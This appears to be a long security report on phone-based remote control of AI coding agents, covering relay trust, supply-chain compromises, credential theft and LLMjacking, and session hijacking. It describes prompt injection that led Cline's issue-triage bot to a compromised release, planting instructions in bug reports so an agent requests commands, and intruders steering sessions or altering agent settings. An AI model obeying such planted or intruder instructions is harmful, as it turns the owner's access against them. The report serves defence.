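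According to HAPI, its relay can't read the traffic, which is encrypted with WireGuard, a protocol for private networks, and TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS. A phone's browser doesn't support WireGuard by itself, so the phone's connection presumably depends on TLS for protection. If the hub's address is under the relay's own domain, a dishonest relay operator could probably obtain a certificate for that address and impersonate the hub. This attack wouldn't work in the same way against Happy, because its app encrypts messages with its own keys and doesn't rely on a web certificate to keep them private.

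HAPI users can also skip the relay and reach the hub through their own server, Tailscale or Cloudflare Tunnel. According to HAPI, this needs no end-to-end encryption because the user controls the whole path. That is true for a server at home but not for Cloudflare Tunnel, since Cloudflare can read the traffic. The tunnel also makes the hub a control server with a public address, so its security depends on the kind of login check that Claude Code UI got wrong.

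Loopsy, which opens the laptop's terminal on a phone, has no end-to-end encryption yet. Its makers acknowledge that the relay's operator can read and change everything that passes through, including a password typed into the terminal. If the user turns on automatic approval from the phone, their macOS password also passes through the relay. The makers advise anyone who doesn't trust the public relay to run their own on a Cloudflare account, though the traffic still passes through Cloudflare. Loopsy has a command for revoking a single lost phone's access, which Happy lacked in April.

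A relay can learn about a user's computer and project before encryption starts. *Code Review*, an issue filed about a client called Termly, found that Termly's server receives the computer's name, the working folder, the project name and the version of the AI tool while the devices are still pairing. The reviewer accepted this as normal for a relay but thought users should know about it. A project name can be sensitive if it identifies a customer or an unreleased product.

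| Client | What the relay does | What its operator can learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Happy | Stores and forwards encrypted messages | Timing, approximate sizes, which devices belong together |
| Happier's cloud service | Stores and forwards encrypted messages | The same, plus internet addresses, notification tokens and some account settings |
| HAPI's public relay | Forwards encrypted traffic without storing it | Timing and amount of traffic, if the encryption works as described |
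| Loopsy's public relay | Connects the phone to the laptop's terminal | Everything the user types or sees |
| Termly | Passes messages between phone and computer | Computer, folder and project names, and the AI tool in use |

The table includes Happier's settings because its server holds the keys to them. Happier's *Security* explains that it encrypts account settings and some credentials with these keys, so an operator with the master key can decrypt them. When a client's web page describes data as "encrypted", someone other than the user may therefore still be able to decrypt it.

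### Trusting the client

Happy's wrapper on the computer runs under the user's account and has access to unencrypted code, commands and replies. A malicious version could send the agent new instructions, answer permission prompts or start the agent in a mode without them. It could also read the user's files directly, including the login for the model subscription.

One command installs Happy on a computer from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software. The user then has to trust everyone who can publish the package, as well as the developers of its dependencies, the other packages it needs to run. Anyone who steals one maintainer's publishing token can release a harmful version under the genuine name, and the Shai-Hulud worm spread through npm by stealing such tokens.

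The phone app is distributed separately, by someone who builds it and uploads it through a developer account with Apple or Google. The Android app that ex3ndr announced had the developer's own nickname in its identifier, which is common for a small project but shows how much may depend on one person's account. Many phones install app updates automatically, so an intruder in that account could send a malicious update to users who never changed the package on their computer. App-store reviews may catch some of these updates, but a reviewer can hardly know which commands a user means to send to a laptop.

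Automatic updates are also common on the computer. seth-with-zest turned off Happy's extra functions with a patch that had to be reapplied after each update, using a nightly job that updated the software and then applied the patch. Even a user careful enough to inspect the program could have received a malicious release within a day without reading the new code.

### Package names and copies

Happy's package used to be called happy-coder. It moved to happy after another developer, franciscop, donated that name, as Happy's GitHub page acknowledges. Nothing suggests wrongdoing, but a new user who compares the current instructions with the launch announcement will find two package names and have to work out which is current. Someone who had installed the earlier package called happy might also be surprised that the name now belongs to a remote control for coding agents.

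Old instructions last a long time in forks, which are copies of a GitHub project that anyone can make and develop separately. Happy Coder's *Mobile Client for Claude Code*, the introduction to one fork of Happy, still has old instructions that name the happy-coder package. People routinely fork open-source projects to fix a bug or try out a feature, and the fork usually keeps the original's logo, description and claims about encryption, even if someone later changes the code.

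HAPI has copies too. One repository with no stars has HAPI's name, feature list and promise of an encrypted relay. Its install command fetches a package published under the prefix @twsxtd, so a user who inspects the repository's code may end up installing something different. HAPI's name adds to the confusion because it is a Chinese transliteration of "Happy", and Happier is yet another client.

Stars help a little, but they measure attention and people can fake them. It is safer to start from the project's own website and follow its links to the repository, the package and the phone app. The user can then check that the registry page links back to the same repository and that the app store names the expected developer. GitHub normally labels a fork with the name of the original, but a copy uploaded as a new project doesn't get that label.

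People who ask their coding agent to install the client may skip these checks. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) reports on researchers who recorded which programs started each installation of a test package. The programs included Claude, Codex and an agent called Hermes. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, said that neither agents nor the people supervising them question a vendor's documentation. An agent that reads an outdated or copied set of instructions could therefore install the wrong package with no sign of trouble.

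### Four supply-chain cases

The best-documented cases involve a chat library, an editor extension, a coding agent and a system for installing plugins. None involves a malicious release of a phone client such as Happy or HAPI, but each shows one way such a client could reach users with code its developers never intended to include.

Lotusbail, an npm package for connecting software to WhatsApp, is the closest example to remote control. Koi Security, which sells tools for detecting harmful software, reported in December 2025 that the package was a modified copy of Baileys, a legitimate WhatsApp library. It sent and received messages as promised, but also copied them to an attacker, along with the user's WhatsApp credentials, contacts and files. Its author had added 27 traps that froze the program if anyone tried to analyse it.

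The package also linked the attacker's device to the victim's WhatsApp account when the victim logged in. Uninstalling lotusbail removed the malicious code but left that device connected until the victim unlinked it in WhatsApp's settings. Koi doesn't report that anyone used lotusbail to control a coding agent. But if a chat bridge had used the package, the attacker could have written to the agent from the owner's account, and an allowlist of account numbers would have accepted the message.

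The lotusbail package was uploaded in May 2025, and The Hacker News (2025) reported more than 56,000 downloads, including 711 in the week before its report. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the number of victims may be far lower. The package was still available when Koi published its findings. It lasted that long largely because it worked, so a developer testing it would have noticed nothing wrong.

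On 27 January 2026, the security company Aikido detected "ClawdBot Agent", a fake Clawdbot extension for the code editor VS Code. Eriksen writes in *Fake Clawdbot VS Code Extension Installs ScreenConnect RAT* that Clawdbot's developers had never published an official extension, so the attackers claimed the name first. The extension offered a working assistant that could use seven AI providers, but each time VS Code started on a Windows computer, it also tried to download and run other software.

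That software included ScreenConnect, a genuine program that IT departments use to control computers remotely. The attackers had configured it to connect to their own relay. Security tools often allow ScreenConnect, and a home router wouldn't normally have blocked its outgoing connection. Microsoft removed the extension quickly after Aikido reported it, but people who had installed it had to remove ScreenConnect separately. The extension used the name of Clawdbot, a remotely controlled assistant, but it wasn't a phone client and didn't need a flaw in the real Clawdbot.

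According to GitLab's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), an attacker used a stolen publishing token to release version 2.3.0 of the coding agent Cline under its genuine npm name early on 17 February 2026. The only change from the previous version was an instruction to install OpenClaw during setup. Cline itself worked as before, and the OpenClaw package was also genuine.

The installation doesn't seem to have done much damage by itself. OpenClaw needs some configuration before anyone can control it from a chat app, and the advisory calls it non-malicious. But the users hadn't asked for it, and the newest version available that day still had the flaw behind ClawJacked. OpenClaw fixed that flaw eight days later. The attacker could also have used the same stolen token to deliver the software behind the fake extension.

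SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* traces the incident to prompt injection. Cline used an AI system to sort the bug reports it received on GitHub, and the security researcher Adnan Khan found that text in a report could manipulate it. Cline's developers withdrew version 2.3.0 after about eight hours, released a clean version and cancelled the token. Miggo reports that they also moved publishing to an automated system on GitHub that attaches a signed record of where each release came from. Loopsy also publishes this way. Such a record makes a stolen token less useful, but it can't show that the code is harmless.

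Users who had stayed on Cline 2.2.3 would have avoided the bad release. Staying on one version until someone has reviewed a newer one is called pinning, and it is common advice against supply-chain attacks. Waiting a day before each update would also have protected Cline users, but it would not have helped against lotusbail, which had been available for months. Both habits delay security fixes, which is risky for programs such as OpenClaw, whose flaws sometimes became public within a day of the fix.

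Pinning also works only if the software checks what it has installed. In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* described a flaw in how Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI installed plugins, which give an agent new abilities. A plugin marketplace could pin a plugin to a reviewed version by recording its commit hash, which identifies one exact snapshot of the code. The agents requested that snapshot but never checked that they had received it.

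A plugin's owner could exploit this by giving different code in the repository a misleading name. The agent would install that code and report that it had installed the approved version. AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because a user who already has the plugin doesn't need to do anything. But the attacker must first control the plugin's repository, either by owning it or by taking it over. AIR says that such takeovers had already affected 925 skills, a related kind of add-on. AIR sells a marketplace that it says was immune, so it has an interest in making the danger sound large.

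Constantin (2026) reported in *Plugin4Shell* on 21 September that Anthropic had fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI had fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not yet released a fix for Copilot, and Google didn't plan one for Gemini CLI because it was retiring the program. The remedy is a simple check after the download that stops the installation if the code doesn't match the pin. AIR argues that marketplaces can't fully solve the problem because the check has to happen in the agent.

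Plugin4Shell didn't involve a remote-control client either. But Happy runs the user's existing copy of Claude Code or Codex, so updating the phone app doesn't fix a vulnerable agent, which users could overlook.

### What open source can and can't do

The best argument for an open-source client is that users can check its claims. seth-with-zest did so with a coding agent's help and found the extra functions, the key file's permissions and the unencrypted logs. An outsider would have had much more trouble finding any of these in a closed program. *Code Review* therefore rates Termly's closed-source phone app as a serious problem, since the app is one of the two places where messages are unencrypted.

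Happy's developers also point out that their relay had only 900 lines of code, which a person could read in a few minutes. Reading it is a good way to check what the relay stores. But if the encryption is sound, the relay is the part that matters least, because the project deliberately keeps it simple and puts most of the work in the phone app, which is much larger and holds the keys.

Reading the source also doesn't prove that the published package or phone app was built from it. Lotusbail was a copy of an open-source library, and version 2.3.0 of Cline could be published without a change to its repository. A user can avoid some of this uncertainty by building the client from source they have inspected, but then has to inspect and rebuild it for each update. Few casual users will do that, particularly when a client has many releases (Snyk listed 48 versions of happy-coder).

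Running one's own relay keeps the stored messages and most of the timing information away from the project. This matters most for Loopsy, because its public relay can read everything. It matters less for Happy, because the relay should see only encrypted messages anyway and the client still comes from the same developers. The owner also has to update and protect another server on the internet.

A self-hosted relay may also be less private than the user expects. Happier's official apps send usage data and crash reports to Happier's makers, even when connected to someone else's server, unless the user turns this off. The person running the server can also choose to store conversations unencrypted, for example to make them searchable. Happier's promise of end-to-end encryption applies to its own cloud service and to servers that keep the default setting, so a developer who joins a friend's or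 an employer's server should ask how it stores messages.

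## Credentials within reach of a remote setup

A malicious client, or an intruder who gets past a control server, can usually copy credentials for GitHub, cloud providers and other services that aren't needed to control an agent from a phone. A developer who shuts the intruder out still has to revoke every credential the intruder might have copied.

### What is on the machine

Most developers' computers hold several of these credentials, though the exact locations depend on the program and the operating system.

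| Credential | Where it usually is | What a thief could do | How to cancel it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model API key | The agent's settings, an .env file or an environment variable | Run requests at the owner's expense | Revoke it in the provider's dashboard |
| Subscription login | The system's password store, a file in the home folder, or the browser | Use up the plan's allowance and perhaps read old chats | End the sessions in the account's settings |
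| Control server's token | The server's configuration, plus the phone or browser | Command the agent | Replace it and remove unknown devices |
| Tunnel login | The tunnel program's settings folder | Open tunnels in the owner's name | Revoke it in the tunnel company's dashboard |
| SSH key | The .ssh folder, or a terminal app on the phone | Log in to every server that accepts the key | Delete the matching public key on each server |
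| GitHub token | The system's password store or a settings file | Read private code, and change it if the token allows | Delete it in GitHub's settings |
| Cloud credentials | The cloud tool's settings folder | Read data, start servers, turn on AI services | Deactivate them, then look for keys the thief has added |

Claude Code keeps API keys and tokens in the macOS Keychain when it can and, according to Anthropic, relies on file permissions on Windows and Linux. OpenCode's apps keep keys in a database file on the computer (The Hacker News, *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys*, 2026). Programs running under the owner's account can read files protected by permissions, including Happy's key file, whereas the Keychain can ask the owner before giving an item to a different program.

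Deleting an API key from the agent's settings doesn't cancel a stolen copy. OpenCode's hosted service, Console, stores a team's keys and lets the team set a budget, but this may not help either, because the budget covers only requests that pass through Console and a thief would send requests straight to the provider. The owner has to set the limit at the provider, and it works best if each tool has its own key, because the owner can then see which one leaked.

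SSH keys are harder to cancel because no company keeps a list of the servers that accept them, so the owner has to remember each one. Tunnel credentials are easy to forget. A thief with the credentials for a Cloudflare Tunnel can connect another computer to the same tunnel, and Cloudflare may then send it some of the requests meant for the laptop. If the thief's computer imitates the dashboard's login page, the owner could type the control server's token into it.

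Revoking a stolen cloud key may not be enough to shut out the thief. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) describes attackers who used stolen cloud logins to create new access keys. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says that thieves with a privileged developer account can also remove billing limits and turn off usage alerts, so the owner may never receive a warning.

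An attacker can also use one credential to steal others. LiteLLM is a program that gives many applications access to AI models through one server, and its master key controls that server. *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that attackers used a leaked master key, which nobody had revoked, to steal GitHub tokens. They then published a malicious release on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. That release stole more credentials and installed a backdoor.

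Credentials that expire quickly, or that work for only one purpose, limit the damage if they are misused. Anthropic's Remote Control uses several such credentials, each with its own purpose and expiry. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, the agent gets a restricted credential, and a proxy exchanges it for the user's real GitHub token. A home-made setup often has a single token for the control server, which works until the owner changes it.

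### More places for a leak

To use remote access, the owner has to copy some credentials to a second device. To save typing, some programs offer a link that contains the access token. Like a tunnel address, the link can end up in chats, browser histories and server logs, but anyone who finds it also gets the token. The phone's browser may also copy its history to the owner's other devices. Browsers don't send the part of an address after a # sign to the server, so putting the token there keeps it out of the server's logs, but not out of the browser history.

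A QR code can carry the same token. If the owner screenshots it, the phone may upload the picture to a cloud photo library, and anyone who later sees the picture can scan the code. The risk is much lower if the code works only once and expires within minutes, as OpenClaw's setup codes for phones do.

A phone client that keeps its token in an ordinary file may put the token in every backup of the phone. An iPhone app can instead mark a secret so that a backup can't restore it to a different device. Remotely wiping a lost phone doesn't erase its backups, so it's safer to replace the token as well. Some terminal apps also sync SSH keys between devices, so an intruder could look for the keys in the owner's account with the app company.

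Agents can leave secrets in their own settings too. When a user tells Claude Code not to ask again about a command, it saves the command, along with any password or key in it. Developers often share settings files through GitHub. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials leaked this way in 1,994 public repositories. Nothing connects these leaks to remote control, but a phone screen may show only part of a long command, and a user who is tired of prompts may well allow it permanently without seeing the password at the end. Deleting the settings file later doesn't remove it from the repository's history, so the owner has to revoke the credential.

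Happy's unencrypted log files would likewise have kept any credential that the agent had printed during a conversation.

### CVE-2026-32897: one secret for two jobs

OpenClaw can leak information about its access token without displaying it. The gateway sends the model provider a system prompt (instructions that come before the conversation), which can include the owner's ID on a chat app. The ID may be a phone number, and the owner can have OpenClaw send a hash instead.

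A hash function turns text into a string, and nobody can directly calculate the original text from that string. But phone numbers are easy to guess, so a provider could hash every possible number and look for a match. Mixing a secret into the calculation prevents this, because the provider can't compute the hashes without the secret.

OpenClaw had a setting for the secret used to hash the owner's ID in prompts. If an owner turned on hashing but left the setting empty, versions before 2026.2.22 used the gateway's access token instead, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-32897* (2026). Anyone who could read a prompt with the hashed ID and knew the owner's phone number could then check guesses at the token by hashing the number with each guess and comparing the result with the hash in the prompt. They could do this on their own computer, where the gateway's limit on failed logins didn't apply.

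The danger depended on how the owner had chosen the token. Eight random lowercase letters allow about 209 billion combinations (26⁸), and a computer that tests ten billion a second would try them all in 21 seconds. A random 128-bit token has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, which would take the same computer around 10²¹ years. The CVE record's statement that attackers "can derive" the token from the hashes is therefore true in practice only of short or predictable tokens.

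An attacker also had to see the system prompts. The provider's staff might see them, and so might an intruder with access to the provider's logs or to a service that passes requests to the provider. The attacker then needed a route to the gateway, which a tunnel could provide. The severity scores are therefore low. VulnCheck gave the flaw 3.7 out of 10 (6.3 on a newer version of the scale), and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 5.3. CISA listed no exploitation as of 23 March.

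Version 2026.2.22 fixed the hashing flaw, but it can't remove prompts a provider has already stored. Anyone who used hashing with a short token and no separate secret should replace the token. CVE-2026-25253, which sent the token itself to an attacker, was far more serious. The hashing flaw is harder to notice, because it affected only people who had turned on a privacy option and the prompt contained nothing that looked like a token.

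### Subscription logins in unofficial clients

Many people pay for Claude Code or Codex through a monthly plan and sign in with their Claude or ChatGPT account. An unofficial client can use that login by starting the user's own copy of the agent, as Happy does, and the agent then signs in and contacts the provider as usual. A client can also obtain the login token and send its own requests to the provider.

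The second method puts the token in a program that the agent's maker didn't write, and that program then sends requests to the provider on a personal plan. If the provider's terms don't allow this, it can block the client or restrict the account, and the user might lose access to the agent altogether. A login can work even if the provider doesn't permit the client, so users should check their plan's current terms before signing in.

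An attacker can also steal the session token. A service issues this token after the user has entered a password and any second factor, so whoever loads a stolen one can skip both. Infostealers, malicious programs that collect saved logins, exploit this. *Hackers Are Stealing Claude Sessions* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes malware that takes over signed-in Claude sessions and uses up the paid allowance without the password. *Infostealer Logs Expose Replayable AI Tokens That Can Bypass MFA* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that infostealers' records contain reusable session tokens and API keys for AI services.

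Some thieves get credentials by asking users for them. Google's investigators found that a group they call UNC6993 ran a page posing as an application form for a community of AI users. The page sent visitors to the real AI service and told them to copy back a block of data that contained an active access token. An unofficial client that requires users to paste in session data from a browser collects the same kind of credential. Its developers may be honest, but the user has no easy way to limit what they or an intruder on their server can do with that credential.

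An API key made only for the client is safer than a subscription login because the owner can limit its spending and revoke it without signing out anywhere else. But for someone who uses the agent all day, the key may cost much more than a subscription, which is a strong reason to risk using the login.

### Who is looking for these credentials

Criminals are searching laptops, web servers and hosting companies' systems for every kind of credential in the table. None of the published accounts below links a theft to a home-made remote setup.

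Shai-Hulud is a worm that spreads through npm by stealing publishing tokens. On 4 August 2026, an attacker published a version of the npm package keyv infected with a variant of the worm, which reportedly reached more than 800 packages within a day. GitGuardian (2026), a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, analyzed the variant and found that it searches 469 locations for credentials, up from 189 in an earlier version whose source code became public in May. The number of locations rose from 89 to 290 on Linux, from 88 to 129 on macOS and from 12 to 50 on Windows.

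The new locations the worm searches include the configuration files of OpenClaw, Codex, OpenCode, Cursor, Gemini and Hermes. A developer who uses one of these agents could therefore lose that agent's credentials by installing an infected package for an unrelated project, even with no tunnel and a perfect login on the control server. The 469 figure counts places the worm searches, so it doesn't show how many developers lost anything.

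Running the agent under a separate account gives limited protection against this worm. Earlier versions searched the current user's home folder, but on Linux the new version searches every user's files if it gets administrator rights. It also changes the configuration of Claude and VS Code to stay on the computer, so removing the infected package may not remove the worm. The infection starts from an installation script, and npm has disabled such scripts by default since version 12.

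A developer who finds this variant should disable its kill switch and clean the computer before revoking any credentials. The security company Cycode warns that revoking them first, which is the usual advice, triggers the kill switch. The credentials still need replacing afterwards, even if nobody seems to have used them. Wiz, a cloud security company, reports in its *Cloud Threat Highlights* for the first half of 2026 that other groups used stolen developer credentials months after the original theft.

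Ordinary infostealers take the same credentials. Wiz also studied the secrets these programs had collected from infected computers. According to IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026), 46 percent were credentials for Amazon's cloud, 13 percent for Google Cloud and about 10 percent for GitHub. Only about 5 percent were for AI platforms, mostly OpenAI API keys. The cloud and GitHub logins on a developer's laptop may therefore attract thieves more often than the agent's own key. Some of the malware was disguised as game files, which suggests that attackers target developers' personal machines, where many home-made setups run. Newer malware targets agents more directly. Coker (2026), in *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials*, reports a warning from the security company Symantec that Aoki can steal keys and tokens from several coding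 assistants, including Claude and Gemini.

Scanners look for files that people have published by mistake. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Are Posing as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek*, from August 2026, describes scanners that used the names of 13 AI crawlers (programs that collect web pages) from eight companies. The scanners requested .env files, cloud keys, private SSH-style keys and password stores. Requests under six of the names came from the same 824 addresses in almost equal volume, which real crawlers from competing companies would be unlikely to do.

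The disguise works on sites that admit AI crawlers by name without checking their addresses. The scanners copied the name of Anthropic's crawler exactly. Like the requests that reached Bruneau's honeypot, these scans endanger a phone setup only if its owner has put such files online.

### From a stolen key to a bill

In October 2026, attackers targeted companies that store many developers' keys. At least nine AI developer platforms disclosed breaches that month, according to *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026). The attackers searched the platforms for environment variables, particularly those that gave access to AI models. One victim was OpenCode's Console, where a breach on 16 October may have exposed the provider keys of 1.4 percent of users. Keys that OpenCode users kept on their own computers were not affected.

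Two weeks later the hosting company Northflank told customers to assume that attackers had decrypted all their environment variables, and some customers reported that strangers had used their AI keys (timeline in Cornelißen, 2026, *Northflank*). At Railway, another hosting company, thieves used customers' stolen keys for about $740,000 of AI services (TechRadar, *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*). *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) adds further companies in early November. Running the agent at home avoids this risk, but a developer who moves it to a hosting platform to avoid opening a tunnel gives the platform the same keys.

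Read and McCarthy, who work for Wiz, followed two stolen company keys. The thieves tested both within 30 minutes of the theft and then made only 14 to 120 requests a day, apparently to check that the keys still worked. After four days, they sent about 800,000 requests through one key in 30 hours, until somebody cancelled it. An owner who checks the bill a day or two after a suspected theft and sees nothing odd could easily conclude, wrongly, that the key is safe.

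The largest bills appear in *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2 November 2026), a report by Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. LLMjacking is the use of someone else's AI account at their expense. Some victims ran up more than $100,000 in a day, and charges at some organisations reached $1 million before they cut off access. The attackers most often got in with stolen cloud credentials, GitHub tokens or session tokens. In several cases, the victim had never turned on the AI services it was billed for, so a developer who doesn't use a cloud provider's models can still be billed for them.

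Resale explains much of the demand for stolen keys. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes a service that sold unlimited access to advanced models for about $60 a month and shifted almost $1 million in costs to one victim. The victims were companies, whose accounts usually have much higher limits than a private developer's. After the OpenCode breach, individual users reported losses of roughly $200 to $1,700, although OpenCode has not confirmed that anyone copied users' keys.

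Large losses can also go unnoticed. Thieves stole a key in March from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and used $600,000 of credits without anyone noticing for weeks (Woollacott, 2026, *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*). METR wasn't paying for the credits, so a private developer would probably notice sooner. But an attacker who sends hundreds of thousands of requests in a few hours can finish before the owner next checks the account. A spending cap at the provider limits losses even when the owner isn't watching, and Google's investigators also recommend restricting which models each key can use.

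## Taking over a session that already has permissions

An intruder who takes over a running session can use the owner's computer, whereas a thief with a stolen API key can use a model at the owner's expense. The intruder doesn't have to know where anything is, because the agent already has the project open and can find the files, servers and commands the intruder wants.

### What a session adds to a password

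Suppose an intruder gets into a session where a developer has been working with an agent on the code for an online shop. The agent has read the payment code, and its command-line tools are signed in to GitHub and a cloud provider. The developer has allowed it to run the tests and upload changes to the shop's repository without asking again.

An intruder who takes over the session can reach the developer's laptop, GitHub account, cloud account and any code the developer hasn't uploaded, all without having to log in. Their activity reaches GitHub from the developer's usual computer with the usual credentials. An intruder who had only the GitHub password would still have to get past any second login step, and GitHub might warn the developer about a login from a new device. If they got in, they would control only the GitHub account.

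Approvals the user gave earlier in the session also apply to an intruder's instructions. If the agent may upload changes without asking, the intruder can have it upload altered payment code without triggering a prompt. According to Anthropic's *How we approach security*, Claude Code in Manual mode requires a person to approve a suspicious shell command even if the user has allowed it before. But this check may not flag the upload, because the command can be the same whether or not the code is harmful.

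The session's history makes new instructions look normal. A request to change how the shop handles refunds would stand out in an empty session, but after three hours of work on payments it looks like the next task, both to the model and to a developer who scrolls through the conversation later. The model that reviews actions in auto mode also has less reason to block an edit that fits the earlier work.

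LeadDev's *Shai-Hulud shows engineering teams have a new AI security problem* reports a survey in which 81 percent of respondents said their AI tools or agents could write to code repositories, and 60 percent said the tools could modify cloud-based productivity and collaboration platforms. Some of those repositories presumably require a second person to review a change before it takes effect, so the 81 percent figure doesn't show how many agents could publish harmful code on their own.

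A session isn't always worth more to an intruder than a password. It stops being useful when the laptop goes to sleep, while a password works until the owner changes it. An intruder also gains little from an agent that runs in a sandbox with no network access and no signed-in tools. A session is most valuable in the setups people build to control an agent from their phones, where the agent runs for hours and the owner has approved many actions in advance to keep it from stopping.

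An attacker may also be able to reach a session through the owner's account with the agent's maker. If the maker's website can control an agent on the laptop, a stolen website login might be enough. *Signing in without actually signing in*, by the login company Okta, examines a 7 GB collection of infostealer records that appeared on Telegram on 2 August 2026. According to The Hacker News, the records came from 5,871 infected computers and contained 44,791 different tokens in a common format called JSON Web Token. About 555 of these probably belonged to AI services. Okta also found 2,937 encrypted tokens, which a thief can reuse without decrypting them. Most of these were from OpenAI.

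Only 1,843 tokens of the two kinds had not expired on the day the collection appeared. The figures don't show how many belonged to accounts that could control a computer. Google has added a feature to Chrome that ties a login to one device, so a copied token doesn't work elsewhere. It wouldn't stop an attacker who acts inside the owner's browser, because the login is on the right device.

### Reading, instructing, approving and changing settings

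An intruder may get only part of the owner's control over a session. Someone who finds a conversation log can read it but can't make the agent do anything, while someone who forges a chat message may never see the reply.

| What the intruder can do | What this allows | What can still limit it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read the session | Copy code, command output and any secrets in it; learn what the owner has approved and when they are away | The intruder can't make the agent act |
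| Send instructions | Use everything the agent may do without a prompt | Prompts that only the owner can answer, a refusal by the model, a sandbox |
| Answer permission prompts | Approve a harmful action, or keep refusing a useful one | The agent must first ask for something the intruder wants |
| Change settings | Turn off prompts or the sandbox, add a device, schedule later work | Limits outside the agent, such as a virtual machine or a restricted account |

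While Claude Code's Remote Control is connected, Anthropic stores the session transcript on its servers so that the user's devices can show the same conversation. Someone who breaks into the user's Claude account may therefore be able to read the session without connecting directly to the laptop.

An attacker who can only answer permission prompts can do little, but the risk grows if they can also influence what the agent asks to do. They could plant instructions in a bug report, wait for the agent to request the resulting command, and approve it. OpenClaw partly separates these two abilities, because someone with access only to private messages can instruct the agent but can't approve commands. This doesn't help if OpenClaw is set to run commands without prompts, which is the default for a single trusted user.

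An intruder's changes to the settings can remain after the intruder leaves. OpenClaw's leaked access token allowed such changes, and an agent that can edit its own rules can cause the same problem.

Anthropic has dealt with one such case in Dispatch, a feature that passes tasks from a phone to an agent on the user's computer. Dispatch can send a programming task to Claude Code or an office task to Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general work. If Cowork can also reach the programming task's folder, Claude Code ignores the permission rules and other settings stored there, because a Cowork task could have changed them. The drawback is that Claude Code also ignores any restrictions the owner had put in that folder, although these still apply when the owner starts a session from the app's Code tab.

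*AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) describes a criminal group that Google calls UNC6780. Its malware adds or alters files in the hidden project folders where AI coding assistants keep their settings, and few people would notice the changes. The group also collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. Users can set Claude Code to record or block changes to its settings during a session. This would help against an intruder who works through the agent, but malware that edits the files directly might avoid the check.

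### When the intruder can answer the prompt

An intruder who controls the owner's phone client can approve their own requests, because the control server can't tell who answered a prompt.

Asking for approval more often doesn't help much against an intruder, who can approve each request with a script. In Dispatch, some tools can require approval on every use, even if the user has chosen to always allow them, which keeps an old approval from covering a new action. Dispatch also automatically refuses any request that nobody answers within ten minutes. This helps if the owner is asleep, but a script can answer almost immediately.

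Requiring approval through something the intruder doesn't control would be safer. An unusual command could require a key press at the computer, or a fingerprint on a phone the owner enrolled earlier. An intruder who had taken over only the chat account or the web page could then request the command but not approve it. This would be less convenient for the owner, especially if they had to be at the computer to give approval.

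Since 25 June 2026, administrators of Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans have been able to require people to verify a device before "viewing or steering" local Claude Code sessions remotely, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. This feature, Trusted Devices, should keep out a thief who uses a stolen login on their own computer, but it would probably not stop a malicious program in the browser of a device the owner has already verified. Anthropic doesn't describe it as available to individual subscribers, who are more likely to run a home-made setup.

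A sandbox or a fixed ban on certain commands still applies when an intruder answers the permission prompts, provided that it was set up beforehand and the remote client can't change it. For example, if the agent's account on the computer can't read the owner's SSH keys, tapping Allow won't give the agent access to them.

### Approving from a small screen

Even if the owner answers every prompt, they may approve something harmful because they can't see enough of what led to it. At a desk, they can open the changed file, look at the web page the agent just read and check where a package comes from. On a phone, they may see only the command and two buttons. A routine request to install a package the tests need can then look the same as a suspicious one prompted by a stranger's bug report.

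Claude Code adds a plain-language explanation to complex shell commands, which is useful on a small screen, where a long command is hard to read. But the explanation presumably comes from the same model that proposed the command. If planted text has misled the model about the command's purpose, the explanation may contain the same mistake.

According to Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork*, Dispatch is designed to report the outcome of a task, such as a spreadsheet or a proposed code change, instead of showing each step. The user gets a phone notification when the task is finished or needs approval. They can open the full transcript, but someone who taps Allow on their phone may well be approving one action in a sequence they haven't followed.

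People who receive too many permission prompts may stop reading them, a problem Anthropic calls "prompt fatigue". To reduce the number of prompts, Anthropic lets users allow safe commands they run often. But an intruder who takes over the session can run those commands too. The owner can reduce this risk by allowing only the exact command that runs a project's tests, instead of every command that starts the same program.

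What a setup does when nobody answers a permission request also affects how carefully people read the requests. If the whole job stops until somebody answers, an owner who is away from the computer has a strong reason to tap Allow. In Dispatch, if a request goes unanswered for ten minutes, the task continues without the action. An owner who doesn't understand a request can therefore ignore it and look into it later at the computer. The task may end up incomplete, but that is usually easier to fix than the effects of a harmful command.

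An owner who sees only results may also fail to notice that somebody else has instructed the agent. Dispatch keeps one conversation that never resets and carries context from earlier tasks into later ones. It can also run tasks on a schedule. So even after the owner changed the password, an intruder's instructions could influence the agent's work, and a task the intruder scheduled could keep running. To recover, the owner would have to check the conversation, Claude's saved memory and the schedule as well as the login.

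### The Claude Dispatch flaw

Anthropic introduced Dispatch in March 2026 to let people send tasks from their phones to Claude Desktop, its app for computers. In November, Gal Weizman showed in *ThisBash Escape* that a browser extension could also send tasks to Claude Desktop. Weizman works for Forever Security, which sells security products for laptops and other devices.

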